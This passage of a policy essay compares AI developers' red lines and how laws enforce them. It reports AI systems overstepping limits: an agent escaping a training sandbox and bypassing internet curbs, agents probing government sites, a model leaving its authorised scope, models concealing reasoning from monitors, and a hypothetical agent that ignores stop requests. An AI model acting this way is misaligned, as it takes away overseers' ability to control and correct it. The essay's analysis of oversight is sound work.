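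Anthropic is trying a rule of this kind for self-improvement. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it will not use a new leading model for research on improving future models' capabilities during the first 14 days after training. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the model. They may still use it for safety and security work once they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally.

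Häggström thinks the offer is far too small. He optimistically assumes that, after self-improvement takes off, it would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears, but six 14-day waits add up to only 84 days. Anthropic can also keep using the previous model during each wait, so it loses only the difference between the old model and the new one. He is right that the concession is small, but the rule is at least easy to check, since the company can record when training ended and which model worked on which project.

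Safety research is harder to separate from capabilities research. Pachocki writes that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been closely tied to progress on AI as a whole. His example is training on human feedback, which made models better behaved and was also key to turning them into useful assistants. During the waiting period, a team could sincerely describe a project like that as safety work.

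Hidden reasoning is the hardest property to avoid building. OpenAI has tried to avoid it since its first reasoning model, o1-preview, by aiming not to reward or punish the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because a model under that pressure might learn to hide what it is doing. Pachocki reports that the company can nonetheless rely on this written reasoning less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything down. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also said that models are getting better at solving problems without written reasoning, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

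The same objection applies to ingredients, because an ingredient can also arise without anyone designing it. Refusing ingredients works well when they are things people do, such as starting a training run or connecting an agent to the internet, but badly when they are properties of the trained system. Only refusing to train large general models would close this gap completely, and a company that sells them can hardly do that.

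### When a ban becomes a threshold

Each form also turns into the other when someone has to apply it. Suleyman's promise about systems that could "run away from us" lacks a test and a judge. If Microsoft added both, the promise would become a capability threshold.

The change can go the other way. Suppose a company promises not to train a model above a certain level until it can guarantee control of the result. If nobody knows how to do that, as Suleyman believes, the promise is a ban until someone solves the problem, and then it becomes a formality. By this logic, OpenAI's duty to halt at its Critical level could have lasted for years, but with Astra it lasted less than a month.

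On 30 November 2026, the leaders of three rival companies made very similar promises. Suleyman told Axios that people should not build what they cannot align. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* declared that the company would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. All three promises are conditional, and none includes a test for whether its condition has been met.

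Refusals and thresholds still differ in who bears the burden of proof. If a safety team can't tell whether a planned system would stay under control, a refusal means that nobody builds it unless the people who want to build it can show that it lacks the forbidden property. Under a simple threshold, work continues unless the people who are worried can produce a test result showing that the threshold has been crossed. Developers who act when they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability shift that burden, which brings their thresholds closer to refusals.

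A refusal also applies earlier, at the planning stage, whereas a threshold usually applies once there is a model to test. By then someone could steal the weights, or the test itself could go wrong. These differences matter more than whether a company uses the word "never". An engineer who wants to know what a pledge amounts to could ask what the company will do if nobody has settled the question.

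### OpenAI's mixed proposal

*People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposes common limits that combine both forms of red line. The cap on how far superintelligence may exceed people is close to a promise never to build, while the demand for safeguards before each step up sets a series of capability thresholds. The cap can rise, partly because people may become more capable, so none of the proposal's prohibitions are permanent.

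Altman seems to have found the idea uncomfortable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes his post from the same day, in which he called it "not a natural position for me to be excited about". He said it was a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

Most of those details are missing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. OpenAI accepts that interpreting shared standards will take some judgement. Of the seven parts of a commitment, the proposal therefore has a subject and the outline of a duty, but no trigger that anyone could apply and no judge.

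Pachocki's essay of eight days earlier is more specific about what should end a halt. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his suggestion that developers should not cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. No successor has replaced it yet, so a limit adopted now would start as a ban. The ban might last some time, because Pachocki doubts that progress on monitoring will keep up with a possible rush of advances in basic training, which he thinks could begin as soon as 2027.

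### A score for predicting text

OpenAI wants to base these limits partly on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the token that came next.

Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The average surprise, called log-perplexity, is

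−(ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.25) / 3 ≈ 0.77,

and the perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. Lower is better.

OpenAI reports log-perplexity, and on its main set of test data GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki associates scores below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and the groundbreaking mathematical results began at about 0.76. He expects further abilities of that kind between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard, the typical probability of the correct token rose by only ten percentage points, from 37% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 47% for the model that did the mathematics.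 It would be about 50% at scores between 0.70 and 0.68.

Perplexity could give some warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which is where ordinary capability evaluations are weakest. Knowing what a program is for helps a model predict its next line, and recognizing a flaw in the program helps it predict how a programmer will repair it. Training a model to predict better in general therefore pushes it to learn many skills, which might include dangerous ones. Developers can also usually estimate the perplexity of a planned training run from smaller runs, so a limit on it could apply before training starts, as a refusal does.

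But the score can't show which new ability will appear. Pachocki himself stresses that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi accepts that perplexity and mathematical skill improved together but doubts that this shows one caused the other, because nearly everything about these models has been improving at once.

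A model with low perplexity can still give wrong answers. For example, a model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.4 and a wrong token 0.6 has a perplexity of 2.5, but its best guess is always wrong. A second model gives the right token 0.9 half the time and 0.05 the other half. Its best guess can be right half the time, yet its perplexity is worse, at about 4.7. Real models are less extreme than these, but *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) argues with a mathematical proof that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between models.

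A bigger weakness is that the score reflects only pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges in the passage quoted by Mint's *Explained*. thezvi notes that OpenAI's published scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that period, including its first reasoning models.

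Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to measure how much models improve without better pretraining. It compares reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the best models gained 10 points a year, models held at a fixed perplexity would gain about 5. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models like OpenAI's. The share could be higher if companies could not improve pretraining, because they would put more effort into everything else.

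Comparing companies is also difficult. OpenAI measures perplexity on held-out data from its own internal code, which rivals do not normally have. Developers also split text into tokens differently. If one model treats "unbelievable" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25, its log-perplexity for the word is 1.39. Another model might split the word into three tokens and give each a probability of 0.63. It would predict the whole word equally well, since 0.63³ is about 0.25, but its log-perplexity would be only 0.46. Suleyman has suggested reporting bits per byte, which removes the problem of differing tokens by dividing the surprise by the length of the text.

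Suleyman has also published a score for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested the model on OpenAI's data and reported 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are comparable because the two companies split text in the same way. Suleyman endorsed OpenAI's transparency but did not accept a limit in that statement.

The measure is poorly suited to OpenAI's aim of limiting AI *relative to people*. Perplexity has no obvious human benchmark, so a score of 0.70 does not show how far a model exceeds anyone. The lowest possible score is also unknown, because some text is unpredictable even in principle. Pachocki expects that as models approach that score, smaller improvements will accompany larger gains in intelligence. The exact position of OpenAI's limit would then matter most where the score is hardest to interpret. A model trained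 heavily on biology could also get a mediocre score on OpenAI's code, yet it might be more dangerous than a model with a better score.

### What stopped work in 2026

With so much uncertainty about tests and promises, it helps to look at what actually made companies stop.

An incident caused OpenAI's pause in September, though accounts differ over which one. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. Constantin also connects it with an agent's escape from a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the agent. The Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused other training, testing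 and tool use for its most capable models.

The condition for restarting looked more like a threshold policy, since OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The company later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Brockman has said that OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint so that engineers could work on securing its systems.

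An alignment test seems to have stopped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned for October 2026. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, and OpenAI's capability thresholds do not measure that kind of conduct. The closest published pledge is Microsoft's rule about authorised scope, which is a behaviour target. The September incident may have made OpenAI stricter about the test result, but the company had a specific finding about this model.

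Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run from November to January is harder to classify. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei denied that the delay was a response to a safety incident or to a credible worry that one had happened. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted to hold the company to a "higher standard of safety", and that it is moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Small-scale research continues.

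Anthropic had declared its AI research threshold met less than three weeks before the announcement, and that probably had some influence. But crossing the threshold does not by itself require a delay, and Amodei presented this delay as voluntary. Anthropic had also told investors in its stock-market filing that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as quoted by thezvi. The trigger was probably management's judgement.

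The delay still makes not training the default, which is what people usually want from a refusal. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic will postpone training again if it decides in January that its safety and security work is not good enough. Training therefore starts only after someone has made the case for it, and Anthropic can hold off without first finding a dangerous ability.

The only one of these stops that a capability threshold clearly helped to cause was OpenAI's restriction of Astra in August, and the break-in at Hugging Face was also a reason for it. No company has attributed any of the stops to a promise never to build something. This is limited evidence against such promises, because a promise that works leaves no half-finished model to pause, and nobody can count the projects that engineers never proposed.

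## Who can hold a developer to its pledge

A promise never to build something is hard to enforce because outsiders may not be able to tell if a company has secretly broken it. Enforcement requires a breach that somebody can see, a person or body entitled to act on it, and consequences serious enough to matter. Capability thresholds do better on all three, partly because legislators have written most of the new laws around them.

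### What a breach leaves behind

A developer that follows a threshold policy produces records that outsiders can compare with the policy. These include test results, the system cards that describe a new model's testing and safeguards, and, in Anthropic's case, regular Risk Reports. The watchdog group The Midas Project made such a comparison in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity. Fortune reported the group's allegation that OpenAI had left out safeguards its framework required for such a model, and had therefore broken California law. OpenAI disputed this and called the framework's wording ambiguous. The group did not need a leak to make its case, because OpenAI had published the relevant documents.

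These records are only as reliable as the developer's own tests, but if a policy promises a test and the developer publishes no result, outsiders can at least see that the result is missing.

A design refusal is much harder to check, because checking it means confirming that something is absent. Alder, the invented company that promised never to build AI that sets its own goals, could sell fifty well-behaved products while one of its teams worked on an agent that broke the promise. A single document might still reveal the breach. The best evidence would probably be the training objective, the rule that determines which behaviour earns a model a reward. If Alder's engineers reward an agent for finding itself a new project whenever it finishes the old one, they can hardly claim that they didn't expect its independence. Internal plans, such as a request for computing power, could reveal the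 project earlier. Staff could also testify about what their managers asked for, including unwritten requests.

A planning document that describes the forbidden system can be more conclusive than a test score, because nobody has to argue about confidence intervals. However, such a document is hard to obtain.

Microsoft already keeps some records that would help. *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes the company's growing focus on agent identities, tool permissions and monitoring of what agents do. An investigator could use records of that kind to find out whether an agent was able to extend its own permissions. The planned Humanist AI Evaluations would be less useful, because they grade how a finished model behaves, and a model can behave well even if its designers broke a promise. InfoCom reports that Microsoft also accepts that many of the behaviours it wants to grade may conflict, so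 a low score on one of them would not necessarily show a breach either.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company would have the best chance of finding such evidence. Anthropic already has some of these evaluators, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Suleyman told Herrera that laboratories had discussed the idea for years but still had to find a neutral third party, agree what the job would involve, set a starting date and settle the details with regulators. Anthropic's arrangement suggests that a company can overcome most of these obstacles if it wants to.

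### California's law and the wording of a promise

The most relevant American law is SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

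California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The framework must explain how the company defines and tests capability thresholds, what safeguards follow, and how it uses outside assessors. This makes the threshold form of red line compulsory but lets each company choose its own thresholds. A company that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty, which only the state's attorney general can seek in court.

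SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If a company redacts a published document, it must keep the redacted information for five years.

The ban on misleading statements matters more for promises made outside a framework. A large developer may not mislead people about its compliance with its framework, and no frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The second rule is not limited to any type of document, so it seems to cover an essay, a podcast or the Humanist AI Code of Conduct.

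Whether the Act covers a statement depends on the statement's subject. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Suleyman's statements about containment arguably concern catastrophic risk, but Microsoft's rule against imitating consciousness mostly doesn't.

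The rule also covers misleading statements rather than broken promises. Suppose Alder's chief executive says in an interview, "We are not building AI that could escape our control," while she knows that one of her teams is building it. The attorney general could act on that because it is a false statement about the present. If she instead says Alder will never build such a system, means it, and changes her mind two years later, she probably misled nobody when she spoke, and the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If Alder had put that promise in its framework, the attorney general would need to show only that Alder had built the system.

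A design refusal can therefore become enforceable in California if the developer writes it into the document that SB 53 covers, but the law does not require developers to do so.

### New York, Illinois and Brussels

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can enforce it yet. After amendments in early 2026, it closely resembles California's SB 53. The state's attorney general will be able to sue large developers that fail to make required reports or that make false statements, so New York will probably treat a promise made in an interview much as California does.

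Illinois has added audits through SB 315, which Amodei listed in June 2026 among the state laws Anthropic had helped to pass. An auditor compares what a company does with a written standard, which a framework supplies. If a project contradicted something the chief executive had said on a podcast, the contradiction would be outside the audit unless the framework contained the same promise.

Auditors' access could still matter a great deal for design refusals, because evidence of a forbidden project would be in a developer's records and systems or known to its staff. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), a June 2026 discussion draft of a federal bill would have had licensed auditors check large developers every six months, with full access to all three.

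By contrast, the main duties in the EU's AI Act do not depend on what a company has promised. A provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice, which explains how a company can meet these duties, also takes the threshold form. A company that signs it agrees to write a safety framework with tiers of risk, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and report to the European Commission's AI Office.

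An essay has no special status under these rules. But the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can act against a dangerous system without proving that anyone broke a promise, so the form of pledge the company chose matters less.

These powers are less useful if the Commission doesn't hear about problems. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the duty to report depends on how one reads a single definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. It suggests reading the duty more broadly and improving incentives to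 report voluntarily.

### Deceptive claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims wherever a company makes them, because Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC looks for a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It has brought many cases against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies, so it does not need a special AI law or a published framework to act.

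This is probably the best legal way to enforce a promise made in an essay, an interview or the Code. But the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and probably few people chose Microsoft's assistant because of an essay about superintelligence. A commitment as vague as "the anti-goal" is also hard to prove false. The case would be stronger if Microsoft advertised to hospitals that its models always stop when told to, and a hospital bought one for that reason.

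An older promise might be easier to hold a developer to. In a list of voluntary commitments from July 2023, Microsoft (2023) said it would implement "robust reliability and safety practices" for its high-risk models, so that they remain "safe, secure, and within human control". This commits the company to a practice and states the intended result. People could easily disagree about what counts as "robust", but if a model escaped human control, they would at least have reason to ask whether Microsoft had kept its promise.

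Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader can mislead customers by breaking a code of conduct if it has told them it is bound by the code and the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. It isn't clear that a code one company writes for itself would qualify. If it did, a promise that a model will accept shutdown would be much more likely to count as firm and verifiable than a promise to serve human flourishing.

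| Law | Does it reach a promise in an essay, an interview or the Code? | Does it reach the same promise in a framework? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if the statement is misleading about catastrophic risk, and was not both reasonable and in good faith | Yes, since the developer must comply with its framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
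| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably not, since an auditor needs a written standard | Yes, through the audit |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Not directly, though the Commission can act against the system itself | Yes, as evidence of whether the company meets its duties |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Yes, if the claim is specific and matters to customers | Yes, on the same conditions |

### Which of these laws apply to Microsoft

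The FTC Act certainly applies to Microsoft. Its revenue is also far above what SB 53's test requires, but it is unclear whether it has trained its own models with enough computing to meet the rest of that test.

The News International's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft is building its own AI superintelligence* reports that Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview, a model from August 2025, on 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might get 40% of that in practice. The whole cluster would then manage

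15,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 6 × 10^18

operations a second. It would need about 193 days to reach California's 10^26, but only about 19 days to reach the EU's 10^25. MAI-1-preview therefore probably stayed below the Californian line and may well have crossed the European one.

Microsoft's newer models are larger. MAI-2 Base predicts OpenAI's test data about as well as the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, so Microsoft probably didn't train it with much less than 10^26 operations. SB 53 therefore probably applies to Microsoft by now, though this is an inference from one score. New York's law uses a similar size test, and Illinois's is probably aimed at much the same companies.

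Microsoft also owns about 27% of OpenAI, but that stake doesn't settle the matter. SB 53 counts the computing a developer itself used, and treats another company as its affiliate only if one controls the other or the same party controls both.

Microsoft signed Europe's code of practice in 2025, so it has accepted the safety chapter. If SB 53 also applies, the attorney general would most naturally enforce Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026. It covers only risks to national security and large-scale public safety, and Microsoft handles other risks through its general AI governance. Suleyman's red line about losing control would fit in the framework, but his red line about consciousness would not.

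The Code's legal position is less clear. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft designed it to work alongside the *Framework* "where applicable". A generous reading could count its shutdown rules as safeguards under the *Framework*, but a stricter one would treat the two documents as separate, so Microsoft could break the Code without breaking the *Framework*. Microsoft could settle this by adding a sentence to the *Framework* that adopts the Human Control Requirements and any design refusals it means to keep. Refusing to do so would be some evidence of how firmly Microsoft intends them.

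### Washington has not displaced the states

Federal law can override state law, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where that happens. As of early December 2026, no federal law has overridden it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In March, the White House proposed to Congress that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July, the FTC asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules can implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power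 to cancel state laws. But Colorado replaced its Act with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, so federal pressure may matter even without a federal law.

Congress is moving towards letting strong state laws stand. The June discussion draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Lori Trahan, the Democrat among the bill's two sponsors, proposed overriding only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections, which improves the proposal's chances. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that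 her version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, but that her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes.

Even a floor leaves room for dispute, because somebody has to decide which state laws are stronger. Industry groups would prefer one standard. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, believes inconsistent state rules would be especially expensive for smaller businesses. That worry is fair for AI rules in general, but much less so for SB 53, whose penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

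### The accord and Anthropic's proposals

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump, but Microsoft did not. Trump called it "morally binding", and no court can enforce it. Its main value may be the auditor, whose findings could give the public or a regulator grounds to act.

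Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that if even one company backs out of a voluntary commitment, that is enough to put the public at risk. On 30 November he proposed five rules for legislation:

- developers assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them
- government agencies or licensed outsiders carry out compulsory tests
- evaluators work inside companies with access like that of employees
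- developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors
- the government can block training or use if a model's abilities pass set limits and its safeguards have not kept up

Most of this would turn capability thresholds into law. The waiting period, a longer version of the 14-day wait Anthropic plans for itself, is more like a refusal because it forbids a specific act for a fixed time. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules, and states to be free to go further than Congress.

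The draft bill that Anthropic had privately given to some members of Congress was weaker. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Department of Commerce could seek to block a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. The bill would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replying to critics that the company would revise the language on state laws. thezvi considers it telling that the company was willing to offer those terms at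 all. He has a point about bargaining, since an opening offer tends to limit what one can ask for later, but the November proposal is clearly stronger.

Some legislators want to put the other form of red line into law. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar said, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Such a ban would solve the problem of who may act against a developer, because a developer could break it without having made a promise. The problem of definition would remain, since a court would have to decide which systems are too powerful to control, preferably before any were switched on.

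### When a penalty is big enough

A penalty deters a company that thinks only about money if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that the authorities detect and punish a breach, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains from the breach. If a company has one chance in ten of paying a $50 million fine, the expected cost is $5 million, and any breach worth more than that still pays.

Suppose Microsoft had promised to halt work for six weeks under certain conditions, and that the halt would delay a model expected to earn $5 billion a year. Skipping it would be worth up to

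$5 billion × 6/52 ≈ $577 million.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2025 was about $282 billion, or roughly $1 million every two minutes. Even if detection were certain, the attorney general would have to prove 577 separate violations to cancel the gain. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million while the bill was going through, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but even the higher figure would have been far too low to cancel the gain. New York's maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

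The June discussion draft in Congress would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. For one violation lasting six weeks, that comes to at most $42 million, which is still far too little.

The EU can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For Microsoft, using the same revenue figure, the maximum is

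0.03 × $282 billion ≈ $8.5 billion.

The expected fine would then exceed the gain if the chance of punishment were above 577/8,460, or about 7%. This is the only one of the four penalties on the right scale.

The two forms of red line differ in how likely a breach is to be detected. Suppose the Commission would catch 30% of broken thresholds, because the company leaves records, but only 3% of broken design refusals. The same maximum fine would deter threshold breaches worth up to about $2.5 billion, but design breaches worth only up to about $250 million. The six-week breach would no longer be profitable if it broke a threshold, but it still would be if it broke a design refusal. The percentages are invented, and the comparison is generous to refusals because it assumes that a law allows a fine for breaking one.

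The sum also oversimplifies fines. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a company that delays a model would still earn some of the revenue later. But a company that breaks a pledge may lose staff and customers, and the Commission's power to take a model off the European market could cost it more than the fine. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim under Section 5, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Shareholders can also sue a listed company that misleads them, which may explain why Anthropic's stock-market filing was cautious about its call to pace the frontier.

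Anthropic's June policy framework recommended civil penalties that scale with global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. By the arithmetic above, such penalties would push large companies to take either kind of pledge more seriously than a fixed cap would.

### Who can object from inside

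Outsiders will often depend on someone inside the company to notice a breach first. At Anthropic, this is mainly the Responsible Scaling Officer's job. Under the 2025 edition of the company's policy, staff could report possible breaches to the officer anonymously, with protection against retaliation, and reports about the officer's own conduct went to the board. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about a possible violation, which the company promises to investigate. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can also halt a release, and it has unusual outside support because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on this power when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025.

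The senior Microsoft executives who make decisions under the *Frontier Governance Framework* are also best placed to declare a breach of it. The 2025 text allowed employees to anonymously report concerns about the framework or about AI governance more broadly. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* states that the company has since strengthened its pre-release reviews. Nobody has an equivalent role for the red lines in Suleyman's essay and interviews, so in practice Suleyman himself probably decides whether Microsoft AI has crossed them.

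Internal review can also fail without the public knowing. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023) records that Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review frontier models before release. In 2024 a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first disputed this and then confirmed it. The public learned of this fairly clear breach only because a former employee disclosed it, well over a year after the tests took place in 2022.

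SB 53 now forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

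The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a violation. Staff in London or at Microsoft's headquarters in Washington state may find it harder to rely on either law. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

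Whether an engineer can safely report a broken pledge also depends on the kind of pledge. An engineer in California who finds that a large developer skipped a test required by its framework can report a violation of the Act. But if the engineer finds a plan to build an agent that the chief executive promised in an essay never to build, there may be no violation to report, unless the essay was misleading about catastrophic risk or the project is itself a serious danger. The engineer would have to make that legal judgement before speaking up, probably without a lawyer, and could lose their job if they got it wrong.

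## How each pledge can be evaded or loosened

A company that wants to do something its pledge forbids can often do it without breaking the pledge, which leaves engineers no breach to report. It can evade the pledge by keeping the words but defeating their purpose, or loosen it by changing the words. Suppose Alder, the invented company that promised never to build AI that sets its own goals, wants to sell an agent that looks for business opportunities by itself. Alder evades its promise if it decides that "goal" means only a system's ultimate purpose, which Alder's engineers did choose. It loosens the promise if it adds "without appropriate oversight" to the end of the sentence.

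Anyone who keeps old copies of a pledge can spot loosening by comparing them with the current text. Evasion doesn't change the text, so outsiders may learn of it only from a leak or an accident. Most methods of evading or loosening a pledge work against both forms of red line.

| Method | Design refusal | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a term narrowly | "Goals" comes to mean ultimate goals only | A new model doesn't count as a "frontier" model, so nobody has to test it |
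| Avoiding the finding | The company calls the property a by-product of training | Staff test late, or with weak prompts |
| Going outside the scope | A partner builds the system and the company sells it | The company uses the model internally, under a policy that covers only releases |
| Changing the text | "Never" becomes "not without oversight" | The level goes up, an easier safeguard replaces a harder one, or a new clause relaxes the duty if a rival moves first |

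A pledge that was vague by honest mistake can lead to the same narrow readings, so timing is often the best clue to whether a reading is sincere. If Alder settled what "goal" meant before anyone proposed the agent, the definition was probably sincere. If Alder settled it a week after the sales forecast, it looks much more suspect. Alder could guard against later narrowing by publishing a few examples of agents it would refuse to build, since a narrower definition would contradict them.

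### Keeping the words of a refusal

Under Microsoft's draft Code, as Help Net Security describes it, models must not "independently initiate goals". A product team that wanted an agent to take more initiative could give it a standing instruction to look for useful things to do, and then argue that nothing it did was independent. The rule needs the word "independently", since a model that couldn't set itself any intermediate goals could hardly plan a task. But the word also lets the people who write the instructions decide how much the rule forbids.

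A design refusal depends on what the designers intended, so a developer can try to evade it by calling a forbidden property a by-product. Suppose Alder rewards an agent for finishing tasks in spite of interruptions, and the agent learns to ignore requests to stop. Alder can fairly call this an accident the first time, but not if it trains the next agent the same way and gets the same result. A duty to remove the forbidden property whenever it appears, whatever the cause, would close most of this gap, but Microsoft's rule against imitating consciousness doesn't include one.

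A company can also buy what it has promised not to build. The people doing this may not feel they are evading the pledge, because different departments usually handle purchasing and model training.

### The models Microsoft didn't train

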